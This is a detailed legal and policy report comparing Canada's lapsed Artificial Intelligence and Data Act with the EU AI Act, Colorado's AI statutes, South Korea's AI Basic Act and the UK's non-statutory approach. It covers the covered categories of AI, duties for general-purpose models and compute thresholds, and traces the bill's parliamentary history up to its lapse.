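# Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act compared with the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and the UK approach

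## What was AIDA, and which laws is it compared with?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian federal proposal to regulate how private companies build, sell and run artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of a larger bill, C-27. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. AIDA would mainly have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to work out what harm a system could do, take steps against it, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system.

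Lawyers call a statute of this kind risk-based because its duties grow with the harm that a use of AI can do. Under such a law, a company that sells software for sorting holiday photographs owes little or nothing, while one that sells software for ranking job applicants has to test it, document it and monitor its performance, even if both products use much the same technology. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, fourteen months before AIDA. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses and impose requirements such as human oversight on high-risk ones. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) observed that the Canadian government appeared to have chosen a risk-based approach as well.

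AIDA had fewer risk categories than the EU AI Act. A company had to decide whether its system was high-impact, and if it was not, the company had to do little more than keep a record of its reasons. The effort required still varied among high-impact systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) (2023), the ministry that drafted AIDA and would have administered it, explained that a low-risk use within this group would call for "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort".

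### Two purposes and two federal powers

Section 4 of the bill set out two purposes. One was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce" in AI systems through common requirements for their design, development and use across Canada. The other was to prohibit conduct involving AI that might seriously harm individuals or damage their interests. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, reproduces both purposes in full.

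AIDA refers to trade, even though it is a law about safety and discrimination, because of how Canada's constitution divides powers. The provinces make most of the law on contracts, property and local business, while the federal Parliament regulates trade that crosses a provincial or national border and makes the criminal law. Each of AIDA's purposes relies on one of those federal powers. Part 1, which contained the regulatory rules, covered only activities carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade, so a firm that built and used a tool wholly inside one province could have argued that Part 1 did not apply to it. Part 2 created criminal offences. As Charland and colleagues describe them, a person would commit an offence by possessing personal information, knowing or believing that it came from a crime, in order to build or use an AI system. It would also be an offence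 to release a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, or to release one while knowing of, or being reckless about, the likelihood of serious harm, if the harm then happened.

The Act did not cover government bodies, or any product or service under the direction of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. Companies had to guard against "harm", which meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. They also had to guard against "biased output", which meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act forbids.

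The bill that contained AIDA also contained two privacy acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the main part of Canada's private-sector privacy law of 2000, and the other act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Both had first been proposed in a 2020 bill that died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. AIDA was new, and it appeared in clause 39 of the bill's 40 clauses.

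### From tabling to lapse

Second reading, the debate on the bill's principle, took six sittings between November 2022 and April 2023. Members had difficulty with AIDA because the tabled text left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations that did not yet exist. ISED tried to fill the gap with a companion document, which it published on 13 March 2023, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Government of Canada publishes a companion document to Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2023).

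The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* explained the intent behind AIDA and had no legal force. It responded to concerns from the public and from industry and researchers. In a survey it cites, nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI could harm society, while 71% thought people could trust it if public authorities regulated it. For the public, the document described gaps in existing law. A person turned down by a biased system may never learn of the bias, and so never complain to a human rights commission, and many sensitive uses have no sectoral regulator. Researchers and firms feared inflexible rules and a stigma on their field. For industry, the document set out a slow timetable: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of consultation on the drafts and three before the rules took effect. On that plan, AIDA would have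 come into force no sooner than 2025.

The House approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Hearings began on 26 September, when Champagne told members that the government would consider amendments. Two days later the committee adopted a motion to obtain the drafts. Champagne sent an overview on 3 October and the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November 2023. The amendments replaced the open definition of high-impact systems with a schedule of seven classes of use, added duties for general-purpose systems, and brought several definitions closer to European and international ones. They also clarified the duties of each party in the supply chain and strengthened the role of the AI and Data Commissioner, who was to supervise the regime. Champagne wrote in the covering letter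 that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for more clarity.

AIDA therefore exists in two versions. The tabled text is what Parliament received in June 2022, and the amended text is AIDA as it would have read with the November 2023 changes. Much of the criticism that people still quote concerns only the tabled text.

The committee almost certainly never voted on the AIDA amendments. It began clause-by-clause study, in which members vote on each clause and each proposed change, on 8 April 2024 and held thirteen meetings from that date. The House of Commons INDU Committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for the last of these, on 26 September, show members still on clause 2, which contained the whole of the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. They were considering an amendment that would have let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. Committees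 normally take clauses in order, and there were 36 clauses between clause 2 and AIDA's. Members of the two main parties blamed each other for the pace. At the 26 September meeting, Rick Perkins, a Conservative, moved a motion accusing Liberal members of filibustering five of ten clause-by-clause meetings, then withdrew it. On 23 September the committee had agreed to return to the bill on 21 October, but the official record, Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists no later meeting on it.

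Prorogation on 6 January 2025 ended the parliamentary session and killed government bills that had not passed, including C-27, which contained AIDA. *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (The Wire Report, 2025) described C-27 as "stuck in clause-by-clause consideration" at the time. AIDA died because the committee stalled and the session ended, without MPs either rejecting its design or endorsing the amended version.

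The parliamentary record indicates that AIDA was not revived in 2026, although some websites say it was. On 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled a new privacy bill, C-36, which brings back the privacy half of C-27 without AIDA. The bill's full title, in Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), names a privacy act and no AI act.

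### The laws on the other side of the comparison

This report compares AIDA with the approaches of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States because the Canadian government's companion document named them as the partners with whom it meant to align. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the report uses Colorado, the first state to enact a broad law on high-risk AI, as the American example.

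**The European Union.** The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The heaviest duties, which cover high-risk systems, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus took effect in late July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

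Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 SB 26-189 repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and still focuses on consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit or health care.

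**The United Kingdom.** The UK has no AI statute, and for some time its government did not want one. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper published in March 2023, asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles are non-statutory, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaches something else, such as data protection or equality law. In their companion document to AIDA, written the same month, Canadian officials also began from a list of existing regulators and laws, but they concluded that a statute was needed to fill the gaps.

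In July 2024, the UK's incoming Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has yet to introduce a bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. The committee called for comprehensive legislation with obligations proportionate to risk, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before a domestic AI bill, and set no date for one.

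Other ministers have taken different positions. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had warned that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models. The government may still gain statutory powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause for the bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

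As of December 2026, no company in these four jurisdictions was yet subject to the high-risk duties of a general AI law. Canada's bill had lapsed, the duties in the EU and Colorado laws had not taken effect, and the UK had no such law. A comparison of AIDA with the others can therefore draw on statutory texts and on the choices legislators made as their own deadlines approached, but not on any record of how high-risk duties were enforced.

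| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Regulated category | Rule-maker | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, tabled text | Lapsed January 2025 | High-impact systems, left to regulations | Governor in Council (the federal cabinet); minister on some details | Minister, able to delegate to the AI and Data Commissioner |
| AIDA, amended text | Never adopted | High-impact systems in seven classes; general-purpose systems | Parliament for the first list; Governor in Council for changes | AI and Data Commissioner, inside ISED |
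| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Banned uses; high-risk systems; general-purpose AI models | EU legislature; Commission for later changes | National authorities; Commission for general-purpose AI models |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Repealed May 2026, before taking effect | High-risk systems in consequential decisions | Legislature; attorney general by rule | Attorney general |
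| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | Automated tools in consequential decisions | Legislature; attorney general by rule | Attorney general |
| United Kingdom | Non-statutory principles; no government AI bill | None specific to AI | Existing regulators, under existing statutes | Existing regulators |

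## Which uses of AI did each law treat as risky?

The EU AI Act sorts AI by use into four levels of risk. *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023) lists them as unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal. The paper is a critique of AIDA for CIPPIC, the technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Its list is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act has the same structure.

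Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the uses in the highest risk tier. Companies may not sell or use AI to rate people on their general conduct and then treat them worse in unrelated settings, to read the emotions of workers or pupils (outside medical and safety uses), or to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The Digital Omnibus added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS.

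A company may sell a high-risk system only after testing it, documenting it and building in human oversight. At the next level down, the Act requires only disclosure. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Spam filters, video games and most other software carry almost no duties.

The EU AI Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under existing EU safety law, if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can avoid the Annex III duties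 by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles individuals.

### AIDA's single category and its criminal offences

As tabled, AIDA regulated a single category of AI system, which it left to regulations to define. It banned no practices but created general criminal offences, most importantly for knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm.

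In the EU, a regulator can stop the sale of a camera that reads office workers' emotions before anyone is harmed, and does not have to prove what the seller knew. A Canadian prosecutor would have had to wait for serious harm, then prove that the camera caused it and that the seller knew of the risk or was reckless about it. Even Canada's amended text only made assessing a person's state of mind from biometric data a high-impact use, so the maker would have had to reduce the risks but could have kept selling the camera.

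AIDA's offences had one advantage over a list of bans, which was that they could cover products legislators had not foreseen. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, became common after the EU passed its Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text of the Digital Omnibus, cites their spread as a reason for amending Article 5. AIDA's offence covered serious psychological harm from any AI system, so a prosecutor could have tried to apply it to the maker of such an app without waiting for a new law.

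### From seven factors to seven classes

The Government of Canada's companion document of March 2023 gave seven factors for deciding which systems were high-impact:

- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
- harm that had already happened
- whether people could realistically opt out
- the age of the people affected, and economic or social imbalances
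- whether another law already dealt with the risk

It also named four kinds of system that interested the government: screening tools for jobs and services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety, such as autonomous driving and hospital triage.

The November 2023 amendments replaced this weighing of factors with a schedule of seven classes, which the cabinet could later change. A system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a class.

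| Class in AIDA's schedule | Nearest equivalent in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Employment, from recruitment to dismissal | Annex III, employment |
| 2. Services: whether to serve a person, what to provide, at what cost and in what order | Annex III, but only for named services such as public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance |
| 3. Biometrics: identifying people, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind | Annex III, biometrics; some uses banned |
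| 4. Moderating or ranking content on online platforms | None |
| 5. Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Medical devices through product law; emergency calls and triage in Annex III |
| 6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals | Annex III, justice, for courts |
| 7. Tools that assist police and other peace officers | Annex III, law enforcement, for specified uses |

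Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada based the first two classes on the right to equality in the Canadian Human Rights Act. It justified the fourth by citing the effect of platforms on society as a whole. The ministry said that moderation software is bad at judging context and can treat people who describe violence they have suffered the same as people who commit it. The EU AI Act has no such class, and the EU regulates the largest platforms' ranking systems under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

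Annex III names four areas that AIDA's schedule does not: education, critical infrastructure, migration and elections. AIDA's broader classes would have covered some uses in these areas. For example, they would have covered a private college's admissions software, because it helps decide whether to provide a service to someone. Canada's Criminal Code counts customs officers as peace officers, so some border tools would have come under class 7. Power grids and water systems did not clearly fit any class. Autonomous driving didn't either, although the companion document had singled it out eight months earlier. The EU also leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law.

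### Colorado's two tests and South Korea's list

Colorado's 2024 Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a person or was a "substantial factor" in one. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The Act covered decisions about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

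The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops legal services and uses a different test. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls Colorado's new law more limited in scope, while Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) points out that it covers more kinds of software. Both descriptions are accurate. The 2024 Act applied only to systems that draw inferences, while the new definition includes a program that merely checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. However, the software now has to affect the outcome, whereas under the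 2024 Act it was enough that it could. The new law also excludes routine scheduling, advertising, search and content moderation. AIDA's fourth class would have regulated content moderation as high-impact.

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses AIDA's term, "high-impact". The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026) defines high-impact AI as systems in specified areas that may significantly affect, or pose risks to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The news outlet Bizhankook counts ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear energy, criminal investigation, employment, loan screening, transport, public services and education. The Act also allows other areas to be added by presidential decree, according to CSET's English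 translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

The Korean list includes infrastructure and education, which AIDA's schedule left out, and it omits content ranking. Like AIDA and both Colorado laws, the Korean Act has no list of banned practices.

### One CV-screening tool under every regime

The companion document cited a large multinational's résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. Suppose a software company sells a similar tool across provincial or national borders to a private employer, which uses the tool's ranking of applicants to decide whom to interview.

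| Regime | Does it apply? | Provision | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, tabled text | Probably, once regulations defined the category | High-impact system | None; lapsed |
| AIDA, amended text | Yes | Schedule, class 1 | None; lapsed |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Annex III, employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Yes | High-risk system, employment decision | None; repealed |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, if the ranking affects who gets an interview | Covered technology, employment decision | 1 January 2027 |
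| South Korea | Yes, if the tool may significantly affect applicants' rights | High-impact AI, recruitment | 22 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Only under general law | Equality Act 2010; data protection law | Already in force |

Three of these dates need a qualification. In the EU, a tool already on the market by the start date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new Colorado law. The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines or open investigations for at least a year, except in very serious cases, according to Shin & Kim.

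The vendor has the most to do in the EU. It must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must then assess whether the tool complies with the Act, which it may do itself for recruitment software, and register the tool in an EU database. AIDA as tabled contained only a general duty to identify and reduce risks, monitor the results, keep records and publish a description. The amended text was closer to the EU's list. The vendor would have had to assess the harm that intended and foreseeable uses could cause, test its safeguards, make sure the tool worked reliably and supply a manual. Another company that supplied the underlying model for such tools would have had to take measures against bias and provide a "model card" describing the model.

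South Korea requires the vendor to have plans for managing risk and explaining results, provide for human supervision and keep records for five years. Colorado's new law mainly requires the vendor to tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits.

The employer has its own duties under most of these regimes. In the EU it must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. The amended AIDA would have required it to set up its own safeguards, publish a plain-language description of the tool and, if the tool caused serious harm, stop using it and report to the AI and Data Commissioner. A purely local employer, such as a bakery hiring in one town, might have had no duties under AIDA, which would have regulated only cross-border trade. The Korean Act excludes users, who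 probably include employers that simply buy the tool. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required a risk management programme and annual impact assessments, but Marmor and colleagues report that the new law removes both requirements and the duty of reasonable care against discrimination.

For a rejected applicant, the new Colorado law is more useful than AIDA would have been. The employer must give notice that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, although the employer has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The EU Act also gives people a right to an explanation. AIDA would have given the applicant no individual rights. The privacy half of Bill C-27 included a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for job applicants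 it would have applied only at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 already forbids employers to discriminate when choosing whom to hire. The ban covers a neutral-looking ranking rule that disadvantages women without good justification. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. If a hiring tool rejects people without meaningful human involvement, the employer must tell them, let them contest the decision and provide a human review. These duties fall mainly on the employer, and an applicant who suspects discrimination normally has to bring a claim. That is difficult for someone who does not know the ranking was biased, one of the gaps Canadian officials cited as a reason for AIDA.

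### Was the category too vague, and then too broad?

Liauw and Krishnamurthy objected in June 2023 that AIDA did not define the systems it was meant to regulate. They said a company could not tell whether the law would apply to it, and a small business would have to consult the Act, the regulations and the companion document to find out. They wanted Parliament to put the criteria in the Act. ISED had argued that setting them by regulation would allow more precision, easier alignment with the EU and quicker updates.

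The government largely conceded the point five months later, when it proposed the schedule. CIPPIC's suggested definition would have helped less, because it covered systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians", which does little more than restate the term.

Laws that define which systems are risky have also had trouble with borderline cases. The EU's 2026 amendments rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the original did not make clear which systems were high-risk. The new version excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that the meaning of "high-impact" in that law remained unclear even after the government published a draft decree in September 2025. CIPPIC was right that AIDA's tabled text gave companies too little to plan by, but a statutory definition would not have settled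 every case.

The amended text listed classes of high-impact systems, but Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, argued in December 2023 that they were so broad that nobody could tell what the government meant to regulate. Almost any software used in human resources could fall into class 1, and "services" could mean anything from insurance to online shopping. No system in these classes had to pose a risk of harm to count as high-impact. The government had to consider the severity of harm when it changed the list, but that requirement did not apply to the seven classes already on it.

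Champagne, the minister, had addressed this worry in the guide he sent with the amendments, writing that obligations within a class would grow with risk and that regulations could treat different categories of system differently. Sookman replied, correctly, that the guide had no legal force. But the amendments themselves allowed different rules for different systems, and they required companies to take account of their size and risks when setting up internal controls. How light the duties would be for a harmless tool still depended largely on regulations that had not been written.

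Unlike the EU's law, AIDA gave a harmless system no way out of a listed category. Software that only schedules job interviews, for example, could well have fallen into AIDA's class 1 because it relates to recruitment. In the EU, its provider could argue that it performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. Colorado's new law explicitly excludes routine scheduling, and South Korea's requires a potentially significant effect on people. Sookman's objection that AIDA listed uses without proof of harm applies equally to the EU's Annex III. His criticism on content moderation does hold up, since neither the EU nor Colorado regulates it through its AI law.

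### Did leaving out the government matter?

CIPPIC's other objection was that AIDA excluded federal government institutions. These institutions already had to follow an internal directive on automated decisions, but Liauw and Krishnamurthy pointed out that the directive had not stopped the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) from secretly using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, in violation of the federal Privacy Act.

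Champagne answered that government bodies already had stricter obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that AIDA would still apply to the AI systems they bought. If a company supplied a high-impact system to police, courts or health authorities across a provincial or national border, the company would have to meet AIDA's requirements.

In a case like Clearview's, the supplier would have had to assess its product for bias and give the police a user manual. But AIDA would not have required the RCMP to follow that manual, supervise its officers' searches or report serious harm. If a federal department had built a similar tool for itself, AIDA would have had no supplier to regulate. The EU AI Act places duties on both the companies that sell high-risk systems and the public authorities that use them, with exceptions for military and national security uses.

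## How far did the 2023 amendments bring AIDA into line with Europe?

International alignment was one of the five areas the November 2023 amendments covered. Businesses had complained about the cost of meeting different definitions and standards in different countries. In the guide that Champagne sent to the committee, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said that governments had not agreed on the key concepts when he tabled AIDA, but that talks at the OECD and the G7 had since brought them closer. The ministry said its changes would bring AIDA nearer to the OECD's definition of AI and to the EU AI Act, which was still a draft.

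### The changes made for alignment

The OECD adopted a new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, less than three weeks before Champagne sent his amendments. AIDA as tabled had covered systems that process data "autonomously or partially autonomously" by means of "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique". The words "another technique" could have brought in software that few people would call AI. The amended text instead covered systems that use a model to make inferences in order to produce output such as predictions or decisions. Fasken's *Bill C-27*, a law firm's bulletin, found this closer to the current understanding of AI. It also noted that the amendments defined "machine learning model" but used only "model" in the definition of an AI system, which left it unclear whether the two terms meant the same thing. The EU's final definition also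 depends on inference, so a company could have used much the same test in Canada and the EU.

The amendments also changed when duties began. The tabled text regulated design and development as such. Under the amended text, a company had to comply only once it made a system or model available, or put a system into use, across a provincial or national border. The EU Act likewise exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Companies would still have done much of the work during development, because they had to finish their risk assessment and tests before the first release.

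Both AIDA and the EU AI Act treat a large enough change to a released AI system as creating a new system, even when someone else built the original. AIDA's threshold was lower than the ministry's guide suggested. The guide described changes "so substantial" that they alter how a system meets its obligations, but the bill's text required only that a change could create different risks or make the safeguards less effective. For a general-purpose system, a change was enough if it made the published description inaccurate. A company that gave its chatbot the ability to browse the web would probably have had to repeat every step required before a first release. The EU's test for high-risk systems is narrower and covers only changes that were not foreseen in the original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.

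The original bill placed most duties on the "person responsible" for a system, a term that covered its designer, its supplier and the company running it. Developers objected that they might be held responsible for what happened after they handed a system over. The amendments gave separate duties to model developers, suppliers and operators, much as the EU distinguishes between providers and deployers.

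Canadian operators would still have had heavier duties than European ones. If an operator had reasonable grounds to believe that a supplier had skipped a required step, the operator had to make sure someone carried it out. A bank that adopted a foreign system with untested safeguards might have had to test them itself. In the EU, a company that uses a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties only in limited cases, such as when it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

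Section 12 would have required a written accountability framework, which the ministry compared to the EU's quality management system. The framework would have had to set out who was responsible for what, how the company managed risks and data, and what training its staff received. Both AIDA and the EU Act allow small companies to comply in a simpler way. The EU requires a quality management system only from providers of high-risk systems, whereas AIDA would have required a framework from operators too, and from companies that supplied or ran general-purpose systems.

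### New duties for general-purpose systems

Champagne tabled AIDA five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tabled text had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. The amended text defined them as systems built for, or meant to be adapted to, a wide range of fields and tasks, even ones that their developers had not thought of. Under section 7, the company that first released such a system had to:

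- follow rules on the data used to develop it
- assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause
- take measures against that harm and test whether they worked
- build in features that let people oversee the system
- describe its abilities, limits and risks in plain language
- make its "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise AI-generated output, either unaided or with free software
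- have a qualified third party assess whether it had met these requirements

Surprisingly, the amended text required an outside assessment for general-purpose systems but not for high-impact ones. A company selling software to rank job applicants would not have needed an outside assessor unless regulations required one, even though a company selling an all-purpose writing assistant would have needed one.

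The ministry asked only for best efforts on AI-generated output because watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the output, was still immature. The technique has since improved, but unevenly. ISED's July 2026 discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* reports that methods for marking images, audio and video are fairly well developed, but text watermarks remain brittle and easy to remove.

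Section 8.2 set duties for the company running a general-purpose system. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argued that safeguards chosen before release would not be enough, because people are encouraged to use these systems in unexpected ways. The company therefore had to keep assessing the risks and have people oversee the system. If it had reason to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were failing, it had to investigate. If the suspicion proved correct, it had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop the system until it had put better safeguards in place.

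Suppose a chatbot with millions of users encouraged one of them to self-harm, who was then seriously injured. Read literally, section 8.2 would have required the operator to take the whole service offline until it had a remedy, even for people using it to write code. The EU Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office, but it does not automatically require them to shut the model down after an incident.

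Section 6 applied to every AI system, however harmless. If someone could reasonably mistake a system for a human, its operator had to make sure it promptly identified itself as AI. Consumer products such as talking toys could carry a written notice instead. The EU has a similar rule but places the duty on the provider. That rule took effect at the start of August 2026, along with one on labelling deepfakes, according to Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026).

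Section 9 covered machine learning models supplied for use in high-impact systems. The developer had to follow rules on training data, take measures against bias, prepare a model card and keep records of how it built the model. Section 10 applied the same standards when a company put its own model into a high-impact system.

These sections may have left a gap. A company that released only a model, not a finished product, could have argued that it had not supplied a general-purpose "system" under section 7. If it did not offer the model for high-impact uses, section 9 would not have applied either. This gap could have affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and build into a product. The EU avoids the problem by regulating the general-purpose model itself.

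### Europe's two levels and the compute threshold

The EU has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also document the model and tell companies that build on it what the model can and cannot do.

The EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). A provider can argue that its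 model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A common formula gives a rough estimate of the computing power used for training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Here is the estimate for two models that are roughly the size of the smallest and largest in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024:

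- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The smaller model used about one-fourteenth of the threshold amount and the larger one used more than three times the threshold, so only the larger model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Both examples meet this test, so the basic duties apply to both models, and the other set also applies to the larger one.

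Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the smaller model, that would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations, far more than most companies use to adapt a model. AIDA's test was based on changes in risk, so a modification that used little compute could have triggered the full list of duties.

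The amended AIDA set no compute threshold. Systems built on either model would have had the same duties under section 7.

| Duty | Amended AIDA: all general-purpose systems | EU: all general-purpose models | EU: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | Yes, for any foreseeable use | No | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Testing | Test the safeguards | No | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests |
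| Describe abilities and limits | To users or the public | To companies building on the model, and to regulators on request | Same |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Yes | No | No |
| After serious harm | Stop, fix and report | No specific duty | Report, with possible corrective measures |

The Canadian cabinet could have added a threshold later, because section 37.1 let regulations distinguish between types of general-purpose system. A threshold based on computing power is useful because developers can estimate that power before training begins. But it measures only the computing used to train a model, and small models can become dangerous as training methods improve. AIDA's focus on foreseeable uses would have covered such models without a special designation, but it would also have applied the same statutory list to many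 harmless ones.

Neither Colorado nor the UK has separate binding rules for general-purpose models. In Colorado, a chatbot comes under SB 26-189 when a company uses it to influence a consequential decision. ISED also lists Colorado among the states that require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. British regulators can apply existing law to a chatbot's effects, and the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' cooperation. California is closer to the EU, since it requires developers of frontier models to publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents.

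### Was AIDA out of step with Europe?

Sookman argued in December 2023 that the amendments would leave Canada out of step with its main trading partners. He had to compare AIDA with an EU law that was still changing. The EU's negotiators had reached a political agreement on 8 December, ten days after Champagne sent his text to the committee, but had not yet published the final wording.

He was wrong that the EU Act "does not directly target models themselves". The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and his own article described the duties negotiators were planning for them. His argument was stronger for models built for a single task, such as finding tumours in scans. If such a model goes into a high-risk system, the EU places most of the duties on the system's provider. The model's supplier must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it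 needs. Section 9 of AIDA would have placed duties directly on that supplier.

Sookman also thought that AIDA's definition of a general-purpose system was too broad. Some of his examples are doubtful, because a fitness app is designed for one field even if it offers many exercises. Speech recognition is a better example, because doctors, courts and call centres all use it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing power went into it. AIDA would probably have regulated some speech recognition products as general-purpose systems when the EU did not.

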